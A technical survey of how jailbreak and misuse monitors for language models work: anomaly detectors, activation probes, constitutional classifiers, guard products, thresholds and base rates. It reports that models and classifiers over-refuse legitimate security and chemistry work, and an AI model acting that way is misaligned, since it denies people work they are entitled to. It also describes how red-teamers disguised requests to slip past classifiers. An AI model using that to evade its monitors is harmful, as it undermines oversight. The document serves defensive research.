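At a distance of 0.98, the two rates add up to at least 2%. At 0.05 they add up to at least 95%.

These results concern how well a finished detector can perform. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) ask in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether an algorithm can learn to detect abnormal inputs from training data that contain only normal ones. Roughly, the task is learnable if, as the normal training data grow, the algorithm's error approaches the lowest possible within its class of detectors, whatever the abnormal inputs turn out to be.

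Suppose 4% of harmless requests contain code and half of all traffic is attacks. If every attack contains code, the best rule is to flag code, but if no attack does, the best rule is to let code through. The harmless training data are identical in both cases, so an algorithm trained only on them can't determine which rule is right, no matter how many harmless requests they include.

The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), states the result formally. If any pairing of normal and abnormal distributions is possible, the task is not learnable for any class of detectors that can divide inputs into normal and abnormal in more than one way. The task remains unlearnable over a narrower range of pairings if that range includes one where the distributions overlap and the class can get arbitrarily close to zero error on normal inputs and on abnormal inputs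 separately. Detectors that only flag or pass inputs easily meet the error condition, because they can avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing and all misses by flagging everything.

Fang and colleagues point out that some of these conditions may not hold in practice, and they derive others under which learning is possible. The operator has to restrict what attacks can look like, either by assumption or by collecting examples.

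### Recognising a new attack method

Qian and colleagues built a detector that raises an alarm when a stream of attack prompts fits none of the known methods. It therefore tests for newness directly, instead of inferring it from the prompts' distance from harmless traffic.

For each prompt, the detector computes a conformal p-value for every known method. A prompt from one known method will usually look strange compared with the others, so a single low p-value means little. For each method, the detector averages the negative logarithm of the p-value over the last ten prompts. It keeps the smallest of these averages, which belongs to the method that fits best, and raises an alarm if that value stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

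Averaging helps because weak evidence from several prompts adds up. When the prompts come from a given known method, the negative logarithms of their p-values for that method average about 1. The main test used a threshold of 2.556, which corresponds to a typical p-value of about 0.08. One prompt in thirteen from a known method would have a p-value that low. But if the p-values were independent and uniform, a ten-prompt average that high would occur only about once in 6,500 windows.

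The researchers also tested a cumulative detector, which adds up evidence over the stream's whole history. It corrects the p-values for the limited size of the calibration sets, which makes it more conservative.

The experiments tested eleven attack methods, including optimised suffixes, automated searches and prompts written by people, on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers held out each method in turn and treated the rest as known, which gave 330 combinations of model, set of harmful requests, held-out method and random seed. In the main test, each stream had 1,000 prompts, and the held-out method took over after the first 500. The researchers set the thresholds without data from the held-out method.

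| | Windowed detector | Cumulative detector |
|---|---|---|
| New methods detected | 45.8% | 64.8% |
| 95% interval | 33.5% to 62.7% | 49.0% to 79.3% |
| False alarms on streams from one known method | 0 of 1,835 | 0 of 1,835 |
| False alarms after a switch between known methods | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The cumulative detector caught more because it could use more prompts. Limiting it to the last ten prompts reduced its detection rate to 37.7%. The windowed detector's advantage is that old prompts stop affecting its decisions after twelve new ones. Removing the correction from the cumulative detector raised its detection rate to 72.0%, but with 8 false alarms in 1,835 streams.

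In a second test, which divided the same prompts differently and used shorter streams, the windowed detector raised 10 false alarms in 2,425 streams and detected 41.4% of new methods. On comparable short streams in the original division, it had raised no false alarms and detected 46.7%. Both tests draw on the same pool of prompts, so neither shows how the detector would perform on a fresh collection of prompts.

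Detection depended almost entirely on how closely a new method resembled a known one. Across the eleven methods, Qian and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between the detection rate and the margin by which the average evidence against the nearest known method exceeded the alarm threshold. Part of this correlation is built in, because the alarm depends on a running average of the same evidence. Still, the result shows that the missed methods produce activations in the model similar to those of a known method.

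A miss of this kind may be harmless if the new method closely resembles a known one, because a classifier trained on the known method may still catch it. To test whether the alarms helped, the researchers replayed recorded prompts that included 1,729 successful attacks on Llama 2, an older model from Meta. They added their detectors to two existing monitors, MTK and Prompt Guard 2, and escalated every prompt after an alarm. On its own, MTK blocked 39.7% of the successful attacks, compared with 47.1% with the windowed detector and 49.7% with the cumulative one. Prompt Guard 2 blocked 30.4% on its own, 37.4% with the windowed detector and 40.0% with the cumulative one.

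These gains are hard to interpret. Adding a trigger can only increase the number of blocked attacks, so the results were certain to improve if the alarms flagged any successful attack that the monitor had missed. The replay also assumed that every escalation prevents harm and that attackers don't react. Of every 100 extra escalations, five to eight stopped attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the rest were triggered by attack prompts that had failed or that the model had refused.

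The detector's main limitation is that it works on streams of attack prompts, not on mixed user traffic. Its false-alarm rates were measured on streams of known attacks, with no harmless requests. On a live service, ordinary requests would probably resemble none of the known attacks, so they might also set off the alarm. An operator could use another monitor to select suspected attacks first, but any quiet attacks that monitor missed would never reach the detector.

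Mixing new attacks with known ones also weakens the signal. When the two alternated every 12 prompts, the windowed detector raised an alarm on 45% of the stretches of new attacks. When they alternated every three prompts, it raised an alarm on 8% of those stretches, although 61% of streams still had at least one such alarm. The test did not include an attacker who watches the detector and times the switches to defeat it.

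### Traces inside the model

Two studies from February 2026 suggest that a model's activations can reveal some attacks whose text looks ordinary. Both used examples of attacks to find the relevant features, so they are better evidence that the activations contain this information than that a detector could find it without such examples.

Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, studied fluent prompts that conceal a harmful goal by changing how the request presents it, which they call the framing. They used GPT-4.1 to generate variations that changed either the goal or the framing while keeping the other fixed. Together with the original prompts and some plain requests, these made a set of 6,269 prompts. They trained a small network to split a model's activations into two lists of numbers, one that reflects the goal and one that reflects the framing.

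Their anomaly detector uses only the framing numbers. It compares each new prompt with a reference set of about 1,200 harmless prompts. It discards the directions in which the harmless prompts' framing varies most, then measures how far the new prompt deviates from them in the remaining directions. The threshold is the 95th percentile of harmless scores, so the detector should flag about 5% of similar harmless prompts.

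Across eight open models, the version that selects the most informative layer had an accuracy of 74% to 94%, compared with 59% to 75% for JBShield, an earlier detector that also uses activations. On Llama-3-8B, however, the final layer worked better than the selected one, with an accuracy of 82% and an F1 score of 0.79. Farzam and colleagues don't report how many attacks the detector missed, but if half of the test prompts were attacks, these scores imply that it missed about a third of them and flagged about 4% of harmless prompts.

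The split between goal and framing was only partial. In the four models with figures in the paper's main table, framing explained 22% to 29% of the variation in the framing numbers, and the goal explained 18% to 20%. The researchers kept some of this overlap on purpose, since removing it all could also remove information that helps detection. A detector based on framing should handle new harmful goals, but new framings are harder to detect, especially if they resemble how ordinary users write. Because the detector flags unusual framing rather than harm itself, it could also flag a harmless but oddly framed request.

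In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) compared how eight models process jailbreaks and harmless prompts. The average size of the activations was broadly similar for the two groups, especially in the Llama and Mistral models, but the groups differed consistently in particular layers. The researchers compressed each layer's activations into 20 features and trained a classifier on labelled examples. It separated the two groups well in all eight models, often from the early layers on.

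They then tested whether these features could stop an attack on a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety training removed, so that the model's own refusals would not affect the result. Whenever the classifier gave a layer a jailbreak probability above 0.7, the system skipped that layer. The test used 100 jailbreaks and 100 harmless prompts, none of them used in training. Of the jailbreaks, 78 failed and 22 still produced harmful output. The intervention also disrupted the answers to 6 of the harmless prompts. With only 100 harmless prompts, the true disruption rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 13%.

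These counts measure whether attacks were blocked, not whether they were detected. A garbled response to a jailbreak counts as a successful block, and an attack can get through even after the classifier has detected it in some layers. The test is also weak evidence about quiet attacks, because most of the jailbreaks were overt, such as telling the model to adopt a persona without morals or to ignore its safety rules. The data contained no optimised suffixes and none of the fluent, automatically refined prompts that Farzam and colleagues started from.

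Most of the 22 jailbreaks that got through were persona or role-play prompts that repeated their instructions throughout the text. Kadali and Papalexakis suggest that other attacks got through because their effects were spread over many layers or were weak in each one, so no single layer crossed the threshold.

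## Trained classifiers and where their threshold is set

A trained classifier learns from examples of attacks, which gives it information that an anomaly detector lacks. The classifier's performance depends on those examples and on where its operator sets the threshold.

### From written rules to a score

Sharma, Tong and colleagues describe how to build such a classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers*, which Anthropic published in January 2025. The method uses a constitution, a plain-English list of forbidden and allowed subjects. For a classifier that guards against chemical weapons, the forbidden list covers acquiring, producing and dispersing the most dangerous chemicals. The allowed list includes cooking, common medicines and school chemistry. It also includes crimes unrelated to chemical weapons, such as counterfeiting money, because other safeguards have to handle those.

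A language model that has not been trained to refuse then writes questions and answers about each subject. Another model filters out any refusals. Software translates and paraphrases the examples and rewrites some as known kinds of jailbreak, so a short list of rules yields a large and varied training set. The developers add ordinary harmless prompts collected from contractors rather than from customers' conversations.

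The allowed list helps the classifier catch attacks and avoid flagging harmless users. In one experiment, adding examples based on that list improved robustness to jailbreaks by more than 40%. Without them, the classifier probably gives high scores to too much ordinary chemistry, so the researchers have to raise the threshold to limit false alarms, which lets more attacks through.

The developers then fine-tune a language model on these examples. To check a prompt, the classifier reads the conversation along with a description of the task, and its score is the probability it assigns to a verdict of "harmful". To check a response, a version with an extra layer produces a score after every token, which estimates whether the full response will be harmful. The service stops the response when this score exceeds the threshold. The researchers also examined what users would have received before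 each block. In a test of 10,000 responses to jailbreak attempts, the system blocked 96.7%, but in 1.17% of attempts the user would have received harmful information before the block.

### Judging harm instead of strangeness

Suppose developers train a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. If it fits them well, its score for a request with features $x$ approaches

$$s(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

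where $q(x)$ and $p(x)$ are how common those features are among the harmful and harmless examples. This score rises with $q(x)/p(x)$, so it ranks requests in the best possible order for attacks like those in the training set. A combination of features that is nine times as common among the harmful examples scores 0.9, even if it is so ordinary that an anomaly detector would pass it.

Real attacks may differ from the training examples, so the classifier needs features that carry over to new attacks. The meaning of a request is a good candidate, because a person who wants instructions for making a nerve agent needs the same information whether the request is framed as a screenplay or a homework question. For the attack to succeed, the response must also contain that information, perhaps in disguise. The classifier can therefore still give a high score to a fluent cover story with ordinary perplexity,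 especially once the model starts to answer.

Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training data. The model refused 14% of them without the classifiers and over 95% with them. The output classifiers did better on these unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones. The researchers suggest that the novelty was in the prompts rather than the answers, and that many of the new techniques made the model write odd answers that were easier to flag. But the same team created both the training data and the test, and the attacks sought answers to only ten questions, so outside attackers might well succeed more often.

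Anthropic trained its classifiers to detect harmful content and also to block prompts that set up a cipher or private code, whatever their content, because a monitor may be unable to read what follows. A parent who invents a secret code for a children's treasure hunt could trigger this rule.

### Guard products on unfamiliar attacks

A classifier can also learn to recognise the wording of jailbreaks instead of their harm. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) found this in several guard products, ready-made monitors that companies offer to chatbot developers. The tests, from early 2025, used 990 plain questions, split equally between harmful, borderline and harmless, and over 5,000 versions rewritten as jailbreaks.

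Two products, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, caught none of the plainly worded harmful questions in some of the most dangerous categories. LLM Guard performed well against some elaborate jailbreaks but caught none that used simple changes to the text's encoding. Jailbreak wording triggered some products even when the question was harmless, such as a request for a hot chocolate recipe. General-purpose chat models did better overall when simply asked whether each prompt was harmful. The paper concludes that none of the five products was good enough for high-stakes use.

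The products' training data may explain some of these failures. If nearly every harmful example uses jailbreak wording and no harmless one does, a classifier can score almost perfectly in training by looking only at the wording. The comparison also disadvantaged products built to detect jailbreaks rather than plain harmful questions. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* defends testing them on both on the grounds that a deployed filter receives both.

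By June 2026, specialised products had caught up with general models on plain questions. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers. The best specialised products caught 93% to 96% of harmful content, about as much as the best general models, and specialised products as a group ran about five times as fast as general models. General models were still better at detecting jailbreaks, with a higher median detection rate on three of four datasets and a lower median false-positive rate. Closed frontier general models cost ten to a hundred times as much as specialised products.

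An operator has to weigh that cost against detection. Waibl and colleagues compare two monitors. One catches 95% of attacks, costs a dollar per call and adds a three-second delay. The other catches 90%, costs a tenth of a cent per call and takes a tenth of a second. Over a million requests, the first would cost $1 million and the second $1,000.

The study's own jailbreak dataset contains 6,406 prompts, made by rewriting 620 harmful and 100 harmless questions in many styles. Including rewritten harmless questions can reveal products that react only to jailbreak wording. But the dataset excludes attacks that adapt to a particular model. The dataset of plain questions excludes borderline requests, so a product with a low false-positive rate on clearly harmless questions could still block many requests from toxicologists.

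Neither study could test Anthropic's classifiers, because the company doesn't offer them separately. The published numbers also aren't directly comparable. Tests of guard products count the attacks that pass the monitor, which Wang and colleagues call the pass guardrail rate. Anthropic mostly reports the attack success rate, which is lower for the same monitor because it counts only attacks that also obtain a harmful answer.

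### The price of the 2025 system

Sharma and colleagues chose their thresholds by first limiting the false positives. They tried different combinations for the prompt and output classifiers and kept those that stayed within three limits:

- at most 0.5 percentage points more false positives than the unguarded model on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT exchanges
- a false-positive rate of at most 5% on single WildChat prompts
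- at most 5 points more false positives than the unguarded model on OR-Bench, a benchmark that measures how often models refuse harmless requests

From the remaining combinations, they chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks.

In a random sample of 5,000 Claude conversations, the classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. With so few extra refusals, the true increase could plausibly be from 0.2 to 0.6 points.

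The paper is better known for over 3,000 hours of red-teaming, in which paid testers tried to break the system's defences. About 183 people actively took part, and none found a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But they were testing an earlier prototype, whose developers had set the threshold for robustness. It refused about 44% of traffic on Claude's public site, which is too much for any commercial service.

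An improved classifier with the prototype's constitution refused 1.74% of production traffic. The 0.38% figure comes from a third system, whose narrower constitution covered only chemical weapons. The testers did not target either of these later systems. The paper therefore provides evidence of strong resistance to human attackers and of low refusal rates, but in different systems.

Some testers got partial results from the prototype by rewording harmful questions until they seemed innocuous. Sharma and colleagues argue that the automated grader scored many of these answers highly because they were long and technical, and that the answers were less useful than their scores implied. Still, harmful questions that closely resemble legitimate ones are hard for a classifier to detect, just as they are for an anomaly detector.

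### Disguise and the loss of ability

After the 2025 paper, testers found attacks that disguised requests or answers well enough to pass the separate prompt and output classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues measured how much two such attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other.

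GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The first attack left the model with about 15% of its advantage over guessing, and the second left it with about half. A monitor can therefore reduce the harm from attacks it misses, if evading it requires disguises that make the model less capable. The difference between the two attacks also suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability less, which the researchers expect to happen.

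### Two stages and a smoother score

Anthropic responded by judging each answer together with its prompt, which made attacks harder to disguise but made the classifiers 50% more expensive to run. To reduce that expense, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade, with a smaller classifier in front of the main one. The smaller classifier's threshold was low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and about 10% of traffic went on to the main classifier.

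The cascade cut compute by a factor of 5.4, though its new, more efficient second-stage classifier would have cut it threefold on its own. Paid testers in the bounty programme made 569,000 attempts and found five serious vulnerabilities but no universal jailbreak. According to a footnote, expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The programme's failure to find one therefore depended partly on who was testing.

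The small classifier read all the traffic and accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost, so the researchers replaced it with a linear probe on the model's activations. A probe produces a raw score, or logit, after each token. A logit of 0 means a 50% probability of harm, and higher values mean a higher probability. One misleading token can produce a very high score, so during training the researchers averaged the logits $z$ over the last $M=16$ tokens:

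$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}z_{t-k}$$

The probe averages logits over sixteen tokens, so it responds more to sustained evidence than to a single spike. If one token has a logit of 8 and the fifteen before it have logits of −2, the average is about −1.4, which corresponds to a probability of 20%, whereas the 8 alone would correspond to more than 99.9%. If all sixteen tokens have a moderate logit of 2, the probability is 88%. On live traffic, the probe uses an exponential moving average, which combines each new logit with the previous average and so needs to store only one number.

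The training labels create another problem, because each applies to a whole exchange while the probe has to score every partial one. Two exchanges might begin with the same harmless paragraph, after which only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% score for the shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each token by

$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

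where $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. With $\tau=1$ and averaged logits of −4, −4 and 3 at three positions, the last gets 99.8% of the weight. The probe can then give the harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises any confident false alarm, which matters because one flag stops the rest of the response.

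When the probe in the final system escalates an exchange, a second classifier also scores it, and the system combines the two logits with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The combination works better than either monitor alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. Paid testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this system and found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. None found an attack that got the model to answer all eight target questions in half the detail of an unguarded model.

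| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and response | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is that the final system uses less compute. The paper compares the final system's 0.05% flag rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but the paper's own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

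The gain in robustness is uncertain. With one vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts, the 95% Poisson interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, which includes the observed rates of all three earlier systems. The systems also guarded different models, and the last two faced partly different questions and rewards. Anthropic itself ran these tests and measured the production traffic.

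### Google's probes for Gemini

False alarms are harder to avoid when monitoring for cyberattacks, because harmful requests closely resemble legitimate security work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind trained to recognise prompts asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with attacks. Google drew on the findings for the probes it now uses in its public Gemini services.

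The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and then tested them on conditions they hadn't trained for, including prompts with hundreds of thousands of tokens. They also prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash itself to act as a judge. Some of the results were:

| Monitor | Ordinary short requests flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Ordinary long requests flagged | Long attacks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
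|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.1% | 11.4% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens | 1.9% | 17.5% | 44.0% | 0% | 3.9% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.3% | 14.1% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

Averaging a probe's token scores over a long prompt dilutes a short harmful request, just as averaging dilutes a gibberish suffix in a perplexity score. Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this, but each extra token adds a chance of a false alarm. Averaging within ten-token windows and taking the highest result works much better on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues chose this probe for further tests, although it missed over 40% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. They conclude that their methods don't greatly reduce the success of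 attackers who adapt.

Google's researchers chose the threshold with the lowest weighted average of error rates on validation data. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. They weighted ordinary requests so heavily because attacks are very rare in real traffic, and they considered occasional flags on security questions acceptable.

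These weights can change which threshold is best. Suppose a monitor misses 40% of attacks and flags 0.5% of harmless requests at a high threshold, and misses 10% and flags 5% at a low one. If the harmless requests are ordinary traffic, the high threshold is better, with a weighted error of 5 × 40 + 50 × 0.5 = 225 against 5 × 10 + 50 × 5 = 300 for the low one. If they are all security questions, the weight on false blocks drops from 50 to 2 and the low threshold is better, with a total of 60 against 201. The rule therefore allows far more false blocks for security workers than for other users.

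Google also tested a cascade that, unlike Anthropic's, uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and sends only the uncertain cases to a larger model. The cascade sent about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a lower error than either monitor alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything. The error bars are wide and overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

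### Fable 5 and the width of the safety margin

In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with its widest safety margin so far, knowing that this would block many harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company accepted the blocked requests so that it could offer the model's other capabilities widely.

A wide margin also limits what a weak jailbreak can achieve. For example, a classifier might score requests from 0 to 100, with seriously harmful ones scoring at least 80. If the threshold is 50, a jailbreak that lowers scores by 20 points lets through only requests that would normally score below 70, which are not seriously harmful. If the threshold is 75, the same jailbreak lets through requests that would normally score anywhere below 95.

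Soon after the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on the model on June 12. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationalities, so it suspended access for everyone. The company said that weaker models could do the same work and that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive tasks that the safety margin normally blocked.

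Anthropic trained a new classifier and restored access on July 1. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, a figure that covers only that technique. The classifier also flags programmers' harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic doesn't say how much more often. Anthropic also says that government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong, but it doesn't give their results.

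Some people who admired Claude Fable 5 criticized its safeguards at launch. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, as calling them "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management at Anthropic, acknowledged that the model would initially block some harmless requests and said the company had wanted to make it safely available as soon as it could.

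Most of the anger Goldman reports was about the hidden restrictions on AI development, not the visible blocks on biology and cybersecurity. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to tools for his work in an underhand way. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, complained that the restrictions would hinder people who use AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic had estimated that the restrictions would affect only about 0.03% of traffic, but even a small share can matter a great deal to the people who send it, particularly if they don't know that the service has weakened their answers.

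Anthropic retrained its biology classifier in August 2026, which cut reroutings by about 85% in the company's own tests. It expected the change to help mainly with everyday health questions, education and clinical work. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, and Anthropic says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research.

Anthropic's reason is that beneficial and harmful research can involve the same steps. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic adds that sophisticated attackers know how to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. The company plans to offer professional researchers access through programmes that verify who they are.

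### Who bears the false blocks

False blocks fall mostly on people whose legitimate work resembles misuse, so an average rate across all traffic can be misleading. The 2025 classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on general traffic, but by 3.4 points on real users' chemistry questions. They flagged 1.5% of questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 26% of the harder chemistry questions from GPQA. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so some of the mistakes come from limited ability in chemistry. Monitors that use less compute could make the problem worse, since Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than their separate classifiers did.

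Even the 0.05% flag rate from 2026 could affect one group heavily. If all the flags fell on a group that sends 1% of requests, that group would lose 5% of its requests.

The most detailed evidence on how such errors affect legitimate users comes from refusals by the models themselves. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) analysed 2,390 exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request had a legitimate defensive purpose. In a post about the study, Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, reports that models refused 12.2% of them outright:

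| Defensive task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Models refused requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. Explaining that the work was authorised made refusals more likely. When refused prompts were retried without such explanations, the refusal rate was 13.7%, compared with 21.8% with the explanations left in.

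Monitors may react differently, so these percentages can't be used to estimate their false-positive rates. But Google's results suggest a similar pattern. Its chosen probe flagged harmless security questions about ten times as often as ordinary short requests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged them almost fifty times as often.

A false block also harms some users more than others. A student can usually take the time to rephrase a question, but rephrasing delays a defender who is responding to an attack. *Defensive Refusal Bias* warns that automated defensive agents may be unable to rephrase or retry. Campbell argues that attackers don't face the same constraints. This is true of attackers who use models without safeguards, but those on a monitored service can also be blocked.

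Campbell recommends that services verify authorisation through the system instead of relying on what a user types, since anyone can claim to be a defender. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program does something similar in biology by giving approved professionals more permissive safeguards. People who can't prove a professional role, such as students and independent researchers, would still face the default threshold.

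## Base rates and the number of false alarms

A monitor can raise true alerts only on attacks and false alarms only on harmless requests. If harmless requests outnumber attacks by a large enough factor, a monitor that classifies almost every request correctly can still produce far more false alarms than true alerts.

### From error rates to precision

Let $\pi$ be the base rate, $T$ the true-positive rate and $F$ the false-positive rate. Flagged attacks make up a fraction $\pi T$ of all requests, and flagged harmless requests make up $(1-\pi)F$. Precision is therefore

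$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{\pi T}{\pi T+(1-\pi)F}$$

This is Bayes' rule, which converts the probability that an attack triggers a flag into the probability that a flag comes from an attack.

A hypothetical service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which one in 100,000 is an attack. Its monitor catches 90% of attacks and flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges. Each day, it flags 90 of the 100 attacks and about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless exchanges. Its precision, the share of flagged exchanges that are attacks, is 90 / 10,090, or about 0.9%.

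Catching more attacks would hardly raise the monitor's precision. A monitor that caught all 100 attacks would have a precision of 1.0%, while one that caught 90 but raised half as many false alarms would have 1.8%. For half of its alerts to be real, a monitor that caught 90 attacks could flag only 90 harmless exchanges a day, a false-positive rate of about 0.0009%.

The ratio of the false-positive rate to the base rate matters most. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks. If attacks make up 1% of interactions and the defence wrongly intervenes in 1% of harmless ones, its precision is 47.6%. If attacks make up only 0.1%, the defence needs a false-positive rate of 0.1% to reach about the same precision, 47.4%. Operators rarely know the base rate precisely, so the paper recommends reporting precision over a plausible range.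 The monitor on the invented service would have a precision of 47% if one exchange in 1,000 were an attack, and 0.09% if one in a million were.

A known flag rate also limits how high precision can be. The final system Cunningham and colleagues tested flagged 0.05% of production traffic. On the invented service, that rate would produce 5,000 flags a day. At most 100 of them could be attacks, so precision could not exceed 2%. Anthropic has not published the base rate on its own traffic, so the system's real precision could be much higher or lower.

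A monitor with low precision can still be useful. The hypothetical monitor raises 111 false alerts for each true one. That ratio could be acceptable if a false alert only sends a user to a slightly weaker model and a true alert prevents serious harm. It is much harder to justify if a person has to read every alert.

### Axelsson's argument

The same problem arose in intrusion detection, where software searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small site with a few dozen users that produces a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so two in every 100,000 records belong to an intrusion.

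Even a detector that caught every intrusion at this site would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught 70% of intrusions at the same false-alarm rate, 58% of its alarms would be real. At a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, about 2% would be real even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms, not its ability to recognise intrusions.

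In a longer version from 2000, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson compared this requirement with published test results. Several systems, including all those he classed as anomaly detectors, had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. The best signature-based system in an evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency, came close to the requirement, but the systems in that evaluation detected a much smaller share of attacks they had not seen before. Axelsson also suspected that the tests underestimated false alarms, because the harmless background traffic had changed little between training and testing.

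His base rate was an assumption, as he acknowledged, and the base rate for jailbreaks is no better known. But the argument holds as long as attacks are rare compared with the detector's false alarms. A later paper, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, describes the resulting dilemma for operators. Acting on every alarm is expensive because most are false, but ignoring them makes the detector pointless. As a middle course, the paper proposes policies based on waiting times. Companies that monitor language models mostly use a second check instead.

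### What a second stage adds

Suppose the invented service sends all 10,090 alerts to a second monitor, which keeps 95% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones. About 85.5 true alerts and 100 false ones remain. This raises the precision from 0.9% to 46%, but the system now misses 14.5 attacks a day on average instead of 10.

Bayes' rule in terms of odds shows why the gain is so large. Before any check, the odds that an exchange is an attack are 1 to 99,999. A flag multiplies the odds by the ratio of the true-positive rate to the false-positive rate, which is 0.9 / 0.001 = 900 for the first monitor and 0.95 / 0.01 = 95 for the second:

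$$\frac{1}{99{,}999}\times 900\times 95\approx 0.855$$

Odds of 0.855 to 1 correspond to a probability of 46%.

The factor of 95 is correct only if the second monitor flags 1% of the harmless exchanges that the first one flagged. Its false-positive rate may be much higher on these exchanges than on ordinary traffic, because different monitors often misclassify the same requests.

For example, suppose 0.5% of harmless exchanges are hard cases, such as questions about security work or toxicology. The first monitor flags 10% of these and 0.05% of other harmless exchanges, so about 5,000 of its 10,000 false alerts are hard cases. The second monitor flags 20% of hard cases and 0.9% of the rest. On a random sample of harmless traffic, the two monitors would still have false-positive rates of about 0.1% and 1%. But in the cascade, the second monitor also flags about 1,000 of the 5,000 hard cases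 and 45 of the others. The system raises 1,045 false alerts a day instead of 100, and its precision is 7.6%.

A second monitor that makes exactly the same decisions as the first adds nothing. However, correlation between the monitors can also help, because attacks that the first catches may be easy for the second to catch. An operator can account for both effects by testing the second monitor on exchanges that the first has flagged, rather than on a general sample.

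Real monitors do tend to raise false alarms on the same kinds of harmless input. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested monitors for agents, which are models that act through tools such as email or payment services. The attacks were instructions planted in a tool's output to redirect the agent, rather than requests from the user, but the arithmetic of alerts is the same. Three of their detectors flagged difficult harmless sessions more often than ordinary ones, and one flagged 38.7% of the difficult sessions compared with 11.8% of the ordinary ones. In Google's tests, the probe and the larger model that formed a cascade were both far more likely to flag harmless security questions than other short requests.

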